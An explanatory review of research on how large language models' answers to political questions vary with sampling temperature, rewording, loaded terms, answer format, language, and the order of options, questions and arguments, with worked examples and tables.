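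Ordinary users may also return to a question after days or weeks. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. The project mainly grades accuracy, so it does not report how often chatbots changed sides. Over ten weeks, chatbot updates and new information can also change the answers.

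### Different advice for the same voter

A model has more ways to change its answer when choosing a party than when choosing for or against. Atkinson and Saproza tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could replace a voting-advice application, using data from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. The model received each person's position on three issues: taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth. Positions were on a scale from 1 to 11, and each person also rated how much each issue mattered to them from 1 to 5. The researchers uploaded the data in tables of 20 voters, and the model chose one party for each voter. They then repeated the whole exercise.

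The second run gave 85% of voters the same party as the first run and about 900 voters a different one. The parties' totals were almost unchanged. The second run agreed with the standard voting-advice formula, which picks the party closest to the voter, for 67% of voters, compared with 68% in the first run.

Individual recommendations can change without changing each party's total because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a voter has a 60% chance of a recommendation for the centre-right CDU and a 40% chance of one for the liberal FDP. The chance of getting the CDU on the first run and the FDP on the second is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, and the chance of the reverse is the same. This holds for every voter and every pair of parties, so on average each party gains as many recommendations as it loses.

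The changes don't cancel exactly, but with thousands of voters the net effect is small. If m voters move to or from a party, and each is equally likely to move in either direction, the party's net gain or loss has a standard deviation of √m. Even if all 900 changed recommendations had involved the same party, the standard deviation would be 30 voters, or 0.5% of the sample. This assumes that the voters' recommendations vary independently.

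The steady totals show that the model's lean is systematic. In the first run, it recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% for the formula. It recommended the left-wing Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Atkinson and Saproza conclude that these biases are a feature of the model's output and that the repeat raises no concern about reliability. That is reasonable for a study of totals, but a voter acts on a single recommendation, which could change between runs even when the totals don't.

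The 85% figure could reflect either of two patterns, both of which would make two runs disagree for 15% of voters. The model may have a clear favourite for each voter and depart from it about 8% of the time, in which case nearly everyone gets fairly dependable advice. Or it may give 70% of voters the same party every time and effectively pick between two parties with equal probability for the other 30%, so that almost a third of voters get advice that depends on luck. Distinguishing these patterns would require more runs per voter.

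A change of party between runs can also stay within the same broad political bloc, as from the CDU to the FDP, or cross into another, as from the centre-left SPD to the AfD. When the model departed from the formula, it mostly chose another party in the same bloc, but Atkinson and Saproza do not break down the changes between runs in this way. Their use of tables may also have affected how often recommendations changed, because the model wrote each one after the earlier ones in the same table, and a random change in one row could influence those below it. Someone who asks for a single recommendation might get steadier or less steady advice.

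### Where the uncertainty goes at low temperature

Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to stop repeated answers from changing can move the uncertainty elsewhere instead of removing it. They studied four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) and four Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion. Their prompts varied in eight features: language, introductory note, wording of the instructions, order of question and options, format of the answer labels, order of the options and labels, and the length and wording of any assigned political role. With a role assigned, these features allow 134,400 combinations. The researchers chose 300 that covered each feature evenly and applied each one to all 62 Political Compass propositions.

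They then examined temperatures from 0 to 2 for the four largest models. They calculated the sampling variance from the models' answer probabilities, so it is a prediction of how much answers would vary across repeated runs, not a measurement. As the temperature fell, sampling variance shrank and sensitivity to the prompt grew, while their total stayed roughly the same.

For example, a model might support a proposition 55% of the time under wording A and 45% under wording B, with users equally likely to choose either wording.

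1. At a temperature of 1, the wording hardly matters. Each wording produces both answers almost equally often, so nearly all the variation occurs between runs of the same prompt.
2. As the temperature falls, the program favours the more probable answer under each wording. That is "for" under A and "against" under B, so the two wordings move apart.
3. Under greedy decoding, A always produces "for" and B always produces "against". Repeating either prompt changes nothing, but switching between them reverses the answer every time.

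The two variances add up to the same total throughout.

| Temperature | Support under A | Support under B | Sampling variance | Prompt variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 0.2402 | 0.0098 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 0.1963 | 0.0537 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 0.1045 | 0.1455 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Two users who each pick a wording at random disagree half the time at every temperature in the table.

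Lowering the temperature can also change the total variance. If the two wordings gave 55% and 65% support, a model using greedy decoding would answer "for" under both, and the total variance would fall from 0.24 to zero. Low temperature removes variation when every wording favours the same side, and turns it into prompt variance when the wordings favour different sides. The flat totals that Debevc and colleagues found may therefore not hold for other models or questions.

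The two model families also responded differently to temperature. The curves for the Gemma models were fairly flat even at temperatures near zero, which the researchers read as a sign of overconfidence acquired in later training. When a model gives its top answer a probability of 99%, lowering the temperature removes little randomness. The Qwen models spread their probabilities more widely, so lowering the temperature shifted much more of their uncertainty from sampling to the prompt. High temperatures blurred the differences between assigned political roles, so the researchers chose a temperature of 1 for their main results as a compromise.

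Language had one of the largest effects among the prompt features, often shifting a model's position by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on axes from −10 to +10. Whether the question came before or after the options mattered less, and storing the model's numbers at lower precision had the smallest effect. An introductory note telling the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" had a much larger effect when they wrote a free-text reply before choosing an option. It moved social scores 0.59 to 3.12 points in the authoritarian direction, depending on the model.

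The Qwen models' scores varied less across prompts with thinking mode on, when the models reason before answering. The spread of social scores was typically 56% of the spread with the mode off, and the spread of economic scores was 85%. The average economic position was also 0.33 points further left. The two modes used different temperatures and length limits, so the comparison doesn't show how much of either change came from the reasoning itself.

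## How rewording, answer format and language change the answer

With random sampling turned off, the prompt is the main thing that can still change a model's answer. Rephrasing a question, asking for an essay instead of a yes or no, or writing in another language gives the model different text to continue, which changes the probabilities of its possible answers.

### Why equivalent wordings get different probabilities

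A language model computes its probabilities from the exact tokens in the prompt, so two sentences with the same meaning can give different results. Training brings their results closer together, because similar text tends to follow sentences that mean the same thing. But people who choose different words often hold different views. Suppose 70% of the training passages that mention "undocumented migrants" go on to argue for letting them stay, compared with 30% of those that mention "illegal immigrants". A model that predicts these passages well has to give that argument a higher probability after the first phrase, even though both phrases refer to the same people. Later training may narrow the gap without closing it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that such associations could explain why loaded terms shifted answers in their experiment, although they did not examine training data.

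Politically neutral phrasing can have a similar effect. "State your opinion" may resemble the start of a debating exercise, while "How do you perceive" may resemble the start of an interview, and people write differently in those settings. When two answers are almost equally likely, even a small resulting shift in probability can change which one is more likely.

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, looked for where in a model a rewording takes effect. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, while it read a political statement. They then gave it a reworded version, replaced the activations at one layer with the recorded ones, and measured how much this restored the original answer. Replacing activations in the middle and later layers, at the last position in the prompt, worked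 best. Those layers feed almost directly into the answer, so the difference is present there but may begin earlier.

### When a rewording becomes a different question

A changed answer is a fault only if the question has stayed the same. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which studies general benchmarks, uses only "truth-conditionally equivalent" rewordings, which are true in exactly the same circumstances as the original. No fact settles a contested question, but a similar test works. If a well-informed person could take different sides on the two versions without contradiction, they are different questions, and a model may reasonably answer them differently.

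The table applies this test to examples from Huang and colleagues, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Alali and colleagues, and *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024).

| Change | One version | Another version | Could one person take different sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "What is your opinion on…" | "What is your view on…" | No |
| Question stem | "What is your opinion on…" | "State your opinion on…" | No |
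| Grammar | Organizers should be able to request a certificate | Organizers should be able to make a request for a certificate | No |
| Negation | Was Russia justified? | Was Russia unjustified? | No, but "yes" now means the opposite |
| Loaded term | Aid to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion" | Aid to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation" | Possibly, by rejecting the description |
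| Translation | A question in Greek | The same question in Turkish | No, if the translation is accurate |
| New content | Are the Palestinians entitled to their land? | Are the Israelis entitled to their land? | Yes |

Loaded terms are the hardest case. Someone who supports military aid to Ukraine might still decline to endorse a sentence that calls its government a regime. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that their paired terms are not strictly equivalent. A changed answer therefore shows that slanted wording affects the model, but it does not show that the model fails to recognise the same policy under two descriptions. Grammar can also add meaning. One rewrite in Huang and colleagues' data, "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request", may imply that organizers should be able to request nothing else.

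Some published paraphrases fail the test. Alali and colleagues treat the two questions about land as opposites, but anyone who favours two states could answer yes to both. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) starts from the question of whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase asks whether governments should eliminate tuition fees, and another asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". A person who wants grants for poorer students and fees for everyone else could say no to the first and yes to the second. One of the two researchers checked all 1,000 paraphrases alone, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have accepted them.

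### Ten ways of asking for an opinion

Röttger and colleagues made the problem widely known. They reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test and found that ten had used prompts designed to force the model to choose a listed answer. Only three had tested robustness other than by repeating the same prompt. They then ran their own tests at temperature zero on up to ten models, all long superseded, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

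One test of wording used ten versions of the opening question and kept the rest of the prompt the same, including an instruction to pick an option. Across the versions, Mistral 7B switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

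These figures count any disagreement among ten versions, so they are higher than the flip rate between two versions. If one of the ten gives a different answer, 9 of the 45 possible pairs disagree; if the versions split evenly, 25 do. Averaged over all 62 propositions, the flip rate between two versions was therefore roughly 5 to 13% for Mistral and 7 to 21% for GPT-3.5.

The models' positions on the compass also moved. When the prompt asked how Mistral "perceives" the propositions instead of asking for its "perspective", its score went from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), a distance of about three points. GPT-3.5's two most distant scores across prompt versions were about as far apart. Both distances exceed the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for the 2020 election. But every version of the prompt placed both models in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass,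 even though the changes flipped many individual answers.

The researchers also listed the four options without telling the models to choose one. Zephyr, a small model based on Mistral, and three of the four GPT versions never made a valid choice, and the fourth GPT version did so once. The Llama 2 models chose an option for 6.5% to 45.2% of propositions, and the two Mistral versions for 71.0% and 75.8%. Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, in 63 it gave arguments for both sides, and in just six it refused to answer at all. Most of these answers therefore count as "neither".

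The kind of pressure mattered as well. When Röttger and colleagues added a consequence to the instruction, such as "or I will lose my job", the GPT-4 versions still almost never chose an answer. The Llama 2 models, which had complied with a plain instruction, stopped complying. A researcher who used only one of these instructions could have reached a different conclusion about which models take political stances.

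### Paraphrase tests in 2026

Newer studies cover more models and questions, but some do not separate the effect of wording from chance. Alali and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 24 issues. In their results for direct questions, at least one of three wordings produced the opposite stance in 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (19%). Mistral 7B accounts for 11 of these and GPT-5 for one. Because each wording was asked only once, chance alone could produce a figure this high. A model that favours one side with 90% probability under every wording would still give mixed answers across the three wordings 27% of the time.

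Alali and colleagues then used the majority of the three answers as a baseline and compared it with the majority under four other ways of prompting. They counted 118 of 216 combinations as stable in this comparison, which tested added arguments and translation as well as rewording. Reversing the question changed the stance in 27 combinations (12.5%), but at least some of those reversals produced a different question.

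Alhetelah and Ahmad removed most of the chance variation by setting the temperature to zero. They gave five models 200 questions about technology, public policy, work and education, with five paraphrases each, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 90 to 91% of answers matched the majority answer to the same question. If 9% of answers differ from the majority, two users who word the same question differently would get different answers roughly 12 to 18% of the time, counting changes to or from "Neither".

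Alhetelah and Ahmad also report Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. It was between 0.64 and 0.67 for those three models but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. They interpret the low scores as greater sensitivity to paraphrasing, and these two models' raw consistency was also lower. But both measures also fall when a model gives the same answer to nearly every question. The two models' answers matched each other on 92.9% of the prompts, which would be likely if both mostly gave the same one-word reply.

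In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on 2,701 Dutch and 10,584 Norwegian real parliamentary motions at temperature zero. They also added detail to the prompt, swapped the order of the answer labels, or replaced "for" and "against" with pairs such as "support" and "oppose". Small models, including Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Llama 2 7B, changed their votes most often. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers class as larger, rarely changed theirs. The models' overall positions among the parties hardly changed under any variant.

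Chen and colleagues found that the GPT models nearly always gave one of the two answers a probability close to 1, so a small shift would not change the vote. Most of the small models were less certain, which helps explain why the GPT models were steadier. At least one variant was not a paraphrase. It replaced the labels with "favorable" and "detrimental", and a legislator can vote against a motion without considering it detrimental.

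GPT-3.5 was among the most consistent models on these motions, but in the earlier study it gave contradictory answers to more than a third of the Political Compass propositions. Moore, Deshpande and Yang also found models relatively consistent across paraphrases. Consistency may therefore depend as much on the questions as on the model.

Huang and colleagues measured the effects of wording and chance separately. They took 239 statements from voting-advice applications and rewrote them in up to six ways, two that reverse the meaning and four that preserve it (for example, by changing active to passive). Two Gemma 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered each version 30 times on a seven-point scale. For Gemma 3 4B, wording had a larger effect than chance but a smaller one than the political content. Its answers typically differed by 0.24 to 0.42 points between runs of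 the same prompt, by 0.63 to 1.23 points between wordings with the same meaning, and by more than two points between different statements.

Huang and colleagues' flip rates, which include failures to change sides when the meaning was reversed, varied with the type of rewrite, from 3.5 to 27.0% for Gemma 3 4B and from 0 to 19.0% for Gemma 3 12B. The larger of the two Qwen models also had a lower highest rate than the smaller, 14.3% compared with 23.0%. The study counted only pairs in which the model clearly leaned to one side under both wordings. Gemma 3 12B had a clear lean in just over half of cases, compared with nearly all for the 4B model. The count therefore leaves out many of the 12B model's near-ties, where flips are most likely, and may exaggerate how much steadier it is.

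*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded a request to rate political tweets and reversed the five-point scale at the same time, so its results cannot show how much each change affected the ratings. Ratings differed by 1.05 points on average between the two prompts, but 71% differed by no more than one point.

### Loaded terms

Politically loaded words flip answers more often than most neutral rewordings do, but the effect depends heavily on the model and the answer format. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped such words, the seven models with downloadable weights changed sides in 24.0% of matched pairs in a forced choice and 9.8% in free text. For the three closed models, the rates were 7.3% and 1.2%. GPT-6 Luna accounted for nearly all of the closed models' forced-choice reversals, changing sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and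 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed below 1%.

Chance explains little of the forced-choice result, because most of these models almost never changed sides when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Free-text answers vary more across repeats, so chance may account for a larger share of the 9.8%.

In both formats, every model also moved mostly towards the side that normally uses the prompt's terms. Users who describe an issue in their own side's language are therefore more likely to get an answer that agrees with them, even if they never mention their politics.

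### Choosing from a list and writing freely

A model can pick one side from a list of answers but argue for the other in an essay. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write a blog post, opinion piece or similar text taking a clear stance on each proposition, then compared these stances with the models' forced-choice answers. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions under most forced-choice prompts but disagreed with them under most writing prompts. Mistral did the same on 23 propositions. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition.

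This one-way pattern suggests that the format changed how readily the models agreed, whatever the proposition was about. In a sample of 200 written answers, the researchers classed 79% as disagreement and 16% as agreement. Most changes on economic propositions moved the models to the right, and most on social propositions moved them in a libertarian direction. But if a format makes a model disagree more, the direction in which its compass score shifts depends on which political side the propositions favor. The apparent change of ideology may therefore be partly due to how the test's statements were worded.

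Wording also changed the models' stances when they wrote open-ended answers. Across ten writing prompts, GPT-3.5 took both sides on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10. These counts are lower than in the forced-choice format, but a general tendency to disagree would also make answers look more consistent.

More recent models show a similar gap between formats. For the models with downloadable weights, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that forced-choice and free-text answers to matched questions fell on the same side in 70.6% of cases. Loaded terms had a larger effect in forced choice for nine of the ten models, but political premises had a larger effect in free text for eight, so neither format is more stable in general.

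*Whose Side Are You On?* compares three ways of asking a model about the same politician's post. The model chose a stance from a list under five differently worded prompts, wrote a reply to the politician, or wrote a comment to accompany the post when sharing it. A second model classified the written answers as support, opposition, neutral or uncertain. The detailed comparison covers one small model, Gemma 3 12B, and 2,000 posts, of which the researchers kept the 1,460 where at least four of the five list prompts produced the same stance. For these posts, the list answer matched the reply in 59.8% of cases and the shared comment in 55.4%. All three answers matched for 714 posts, which is 48.9% of those kept and 36% of the original 2,000.

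Much of this disagreement did not involve a change from support to opposition. Two annotators examined 30 cases of disagreement, each with three answers. They found that 22 of the 90 answers agreed or disagreed only weakly, and that the second model had labelled three wrongly. Such errors may be more common in the full set, because in a separate check of 35 posts, the second model labelled 31 replies and 28 shared comments correctly.

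The training that turns a model into an assistant made neutral answers more common. When choosing from the list, Gemma 3 12B gave a neutral answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the base version, which lacks this training. Agreement among list prompts was also lower for the assistant version, at 49.5% against 60.8%. When the researchers excluded neutral and uncertain answers, agreement was almost equal, at 68.2% and 67.8%. The extra inconsistency therefore came from moves to and from "neither", not from flips. Larger models were not reliably more consistent in this study. Agreement rose with size in the DeepSeek family, but the 4-billion-parameter Gemma was more consistent than the 12-billion-parameter one.

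Scoring methods can also create apparent differences. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to prompts on standard benchmarks comes from rigid scoring that rejects correct answers when they are worded unexpectedly. Contested questions have no correct answers, but a program that looks only for "agree" or "disagree" can still misread a political answer because of its wording.

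Free text is closer to ordinary use than a numbered list of opinions, which people rarely give a chatbot, but they also rarely tell it to take a clear stance. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) uses more realistic requests for help with writing about 107 issues in Sweden's 2026 election. It counts a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its answers fall into one category. GPT had a clear tendency on 84 issues (78.5%), and DeepSeek had one on 45.8% of issues. GPT's apparent consistency came mostly from neutrality, which was its majority category on 77 of those 84 issues. The categories also separate fully supportive from mostly supportive text, so a model without a clear tendency has not necessarily changed sides.

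A forced choice is still the right test for some uses. A company that has a model fill in surveys or sort policy proposals into "approve" and "reject" needs to know how stable those one-word answers are, and it would learn little about that from essay results. Questionnaires are likewise a poor guide to the essays that students and speechwriters request.

### Asking in another language

Translating a question changes every word but should in principle leave its content the same. Alali and colleagues translated their questions into the main languages of the countries concerned and tested seven models. For seven disputes between countries with different languages, they compared each model's answers in the two languages. The stance reversed in 18 of 49 combinations of model and dispute (36.7%). GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands when prompted in Greek and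 Turkey's claim when prompted in Turkish.

Alali and colleagues say the stances reverse because a prompt in Turkish makes the model rely more on patterns from Turkish text, which more often defends the Turkish position. Chance may still account for some of the reversals, because each stance is the majority of only three answers. If each answer had a 70% probability of supporting the same country, whichever language the prompt used, the two majorities would differ 34% of the time. But Alali and colleagues also report that models tended to support the country whose language the prompt used, which chance would not explain.

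Machine translation may have changed the meaning of some questions. The English prompt about the war in Ukraine asks which side "is justified". The Ukrainian version keeps this meaning, but the Russian one asks roughly which side "acted" in the conflict. If a model answered the Russian prompt differently, the cause could be the mistranslation rather than the language. The error seems to have had little effect, since all seven models supported Ukraine in both languages.

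A much larger experiment on the same war also found that language changed the strength of the answers but not which side they favoured overall. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. Ten repetitions of each prompt gave 67,200 ratings. The score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The score was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. Even the weakest score, −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, favoured Ukraine. These are averages over three models and 20 statements, so answers to individual statements could still have switched sides between languages.

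Chupilkin matched the scores to countries through their official languages. Countries tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia when answers in their languages were less pro-Ukrainian (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). Among 41 donor countries, those with more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to give more aid to Ukraine relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of magnitude 0.71). Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text, and cites work by Waight and colleagues (2026) in which extra training on Chinese state media shifted models' answers. Chupilkin does not trace any propaganda through the training data. Models' weaker skills in some languages might also explain some of the pattern. If a model understands less of a statement in Sango than in Ukrainian, its ratings may drift towards the middle, which would look like a shift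 towards Russia.

The effect of language on a model's answers varies with the prompt, so a researcher cannot measure it once and subtract it. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* compares answers to one questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Under a neutral prompt, Qwen 2.5's answers showed no clear shift between any two of these languages. When it was told to answer as a supporter of one of five Argentine political movements, its answers shifted clearly between Spanish and English for two of the five.

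## How the order of options, questions and arguments changes the answer

A model can also change sides when only the order of the words in a prompt changes. A researcher may list "disagree" before "agree", a user may ask about taxes before immigration, and a search tool may put an article against a policy ahead of one in favour. A model computes its answer from the whole sequence of text, so any of these orderings can change how likely it is to take each side.

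### The order of answer options

When a model picks from a list, it may favour a position, such as the first line, or a label, such as the letter A. These two biases look the same if A always comes first. Debevc and colleagues therefore presented the options in four arrangements, with the order of the answers, the labels, both or neither reversed. The table shows how two models that ignored the question would respond.

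| Arrangement | First line | Last line | Model that always picks the first line | Model that always picks "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A. Strongly disagree | D. Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Answers reversed | A. Strongly agree | D. Strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Labels reversed | D. Strongly disagree | A. Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
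| Both reversed | D. Strongly agree | A. Strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

Each model strongly disagrees twice and strongly agrees twice, so its average is neutral. Reversing the answers alone would cancel both habits, but reversing the labels as well shows which habit a model has. Averaging does not correct a model that strongly agrees with everything, because that model gives the same answer in all four arrangements. A user who sees only one arrangement still gets the biased answer, because the correction applies only to the average.

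Without the correction, layout alone can produce a political position. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", gets an authoritarian score of +4.36 on the Political Compass. Its economic score is 0.0 because agreeing moves the score right on nine propositions and left on nine. On the social axis, agreeing moves the score one way on 31 propositions and the other way on 12, which leaves 19 uncancelled. A strong answer moves the social score about 0.235 points from the midpoint on average, and 19 × 0.235 is about 4.5, close to the calculated 4.36. If the options ran in the opposite order, the same habit would make the model look about equally libertarian.

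Researchers disagree about whether models more often favour an option's letter or its position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the dispute. In one experiment it describes, removing the letters from exam questions cut a measure of GPT-3.5's option bias from 5.5 to 1.0, which suggests that the letters caused most of it. For Falcon 7B, the measure fell only from 28.7 to 13.7. Other work found that 43 models favoured "A" even when the options were in random order. According to *GYROval*, neither telling a model that the order is random nor asking it to reason before answering removes the bias.

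The size of the effect varies greatly between models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale for half of the survey answers it collected from versions of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The average answer shifted by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, towards whichever options came last. On a question with four evenly spaced answers, that is more than half the distance from one answer to the next.

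Some larger models are also sensitive to option order. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares repeated answers to US election survey questions with the options in a fixed order and with them shuffled. It measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected score on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, shuffling lowered kappa from 0.98 to 0.77 on the 2022 questions and from 0.98 to 0.83 on the 2024 questions. If the model's answers were split evenly between two options, a kappa of 0.98 would mean that two runs disagreed 1% of the time, and a kappa of 0.77 that they disagreed about 11% of the time. Random variation between runs therefore explains little of the disagreement seen when the options are shuffled.

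In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, the order of the options mostly had small effects. Each model answered each question 33 times, 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times with them flipped. All 33 answers were the same in 82.7% of model-question pairs, and being listed first raised an option's share of answers by only 2.1 percentage points. GPT-5 mini was an exception, with shifts of up to 23 points when it had to answer yes or no.

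### Earlier questions in the same conversation

Question order affects people too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked half its respondents about the honesty of Bill Clinton and then Al Gore, and the other half about the two in the reverse order. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second. Gore's was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second.

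A chatbot normally receives the conversation so far with each new message, so its earlier answers become part of the prompt for the next one. Those answers also suggest what kind of person is answering. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, many models predicted people's answers to a political question better than chance when the prompt contained those people's answers to other questions. A model may treat its own earlier answers in a similar way, so that a few progressive answers make another more likely.

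A random difference in an early answer can therefore shift later answers systematically. Suppose a model supports a wealth tax in 60% of runs. When asked about rent control next, suppose it supports that in 80% of the runs where it supported the tax and 40% of the runs where it didn't. Two users who ask both questions in the same order can then have different probabilities of seeing the model support rent control, because it happened to answer them differently on the tax.

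An early study of ChatGPT's politics, *More Human than Human* by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), gave the model a questionnaire 100 times with the questions in random order. This averages out the effect of order, but the average alone doesn't show how large that effect is.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect of one earlier answer. The experiment covered 22 models with downloadable weights and 3,600 ordered pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong inserted the first answer instead of letting the model choose it, so the two versions of each conversation differed by only one token, "Yes" or "No". Switching that token changed the probability of "Yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in Qwen3 0.6B.

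An earlier "Yes" doesn't always make another "Yes" more likely. It did so for 93% of pairs in the base version of Mistral 7B but 19% in Llama 3.1 8B. For one version of Qwen3 4B, the share was 12% when the system prompt asked the model to answer as a survey respondent and 81% when the prompt cast it as a helpful assistant. A deployer's instructions can therefore reverse the effect of an earlier answer.

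Some of this influence is reasonable, since someone who has just called chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. The questions covered activities, foods, animals and social groups, and few were political (such as "Are most politicians honest?"). The experiment shows how one answer can influence the next, but the percentages may not apply to contested political questions.

Kang tested the same version of Qwen3 4B on 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from historical surveys by Gallup, Pew and others. Kang read the model's probabilities for the second question after each possible answer to the first, then weighted the results by how likely each first answer was. In 12 of the 18 pairs, moving a question from first to second place changed the probability of its answer by more than 25 percentage points. In four pairs, the change was less than three points for both questions.

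The effect of question order could depend heavily on how the answer options were labelled. For one pair of questions from a 2008 survey, with options labelled A and B, reversing the question order shifted the model's two answers by a combined 146 percentage points out of a possible 200. After Kang swapped the labels, the combined shift was only three points.

The model usually gave one answer a probability above 99%. Slight prompt changes easily flip near-ties, but here they also flipped some near-certain answers, so a high probability under one prompt doesn't guarantee the same answer under another. Kang tested only one small model, and Armstrong's results suggest that the pattern could differ under another system prompt.

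*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares people's answers to a survey about affordable housing with answers simulated by models. Some respondents first consider housing nearby, and others start with housing farther away. The order changed the estimated effect of proximity for all four models in the main comparison, by 0.10 to 0.37 on the study's scale. The change for human respondents was 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the margin of error on the human figure includes shifts as large as those of two of the models, so the result does not establish that models are more sensitive to question order than people.

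### The order of arguments for and against

Users often give a chatbot material on both sides of an issue, for example by pasting in two articles or asking it to search the web. Testing whether the order matters requires giving the model the same two arguments in both orders.

Suppose a model supports a carbon tax in 60% of runs when the prompt contains no arguments. With arguments on both sides, it supports the tax in 65% of runs when the case for it comes last and in 45% when the case against it comes last. The order effect is the 20-point difference between these two rates. It can't be a response to new information, because both prompts contain the same arguments. Support averages 55% over the two orders, so the effect of the arguments themselves is a 5-point drop from the original 60%.

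Published experiments that do this for a single model and a contested political question are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from court cases. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave models the facts of 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. The judges had disagreed in every case, so, as with contested political questions, competent people had reached opposite conclusions. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, wrote arguments for the parties. Those two were also among the models that chose a winner, and the researchers tested these judging models in 20 configurations.

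Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Some of these changes, particularly at the lower end, may be ordinary variation between runs. But verdicts chosen at random would change only about half the time, so a rate of 58% suggests that position often decided the case. Suttle and Lillis point out that such a model can look resistant to persuasion. If it picks a winner by position, the quality of the arguments makes little difference to its verdict, even though it has no firm view of the case.

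Speaking order may also affect the positions models take when they debate each other. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) assigned three copies of a model the roles of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, and tried all six speaking orders. A separate model scored their attitudes from 1 to 7. In debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence, the order had a statistically significant effect on average scores. All three speakers leaned further right early in the debate when the Republican spoke first, and further left when the Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the closing statements, after ten rounds.

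This experiment changes the content of the arguments as well as their order, because each speaker responds to what came before. Bandaru and colleagues also report average attitudes, not how often a speaker changed sides. Their results suggest that the opening argument can influence the early part of a discussion, but they don't show how often a chatbot would change sides if a user swapped the order of two articles.

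### When a new argument changes the answer

Adding an argument gives the model new information, so a changed answer may be reasonable. A person who has heard only the case for rent control might change their mind after learning about its effect on construction. Researchers can judge such changes by checking whether relevant, well-made arguments influence the model more than irrelevant or weak ones.

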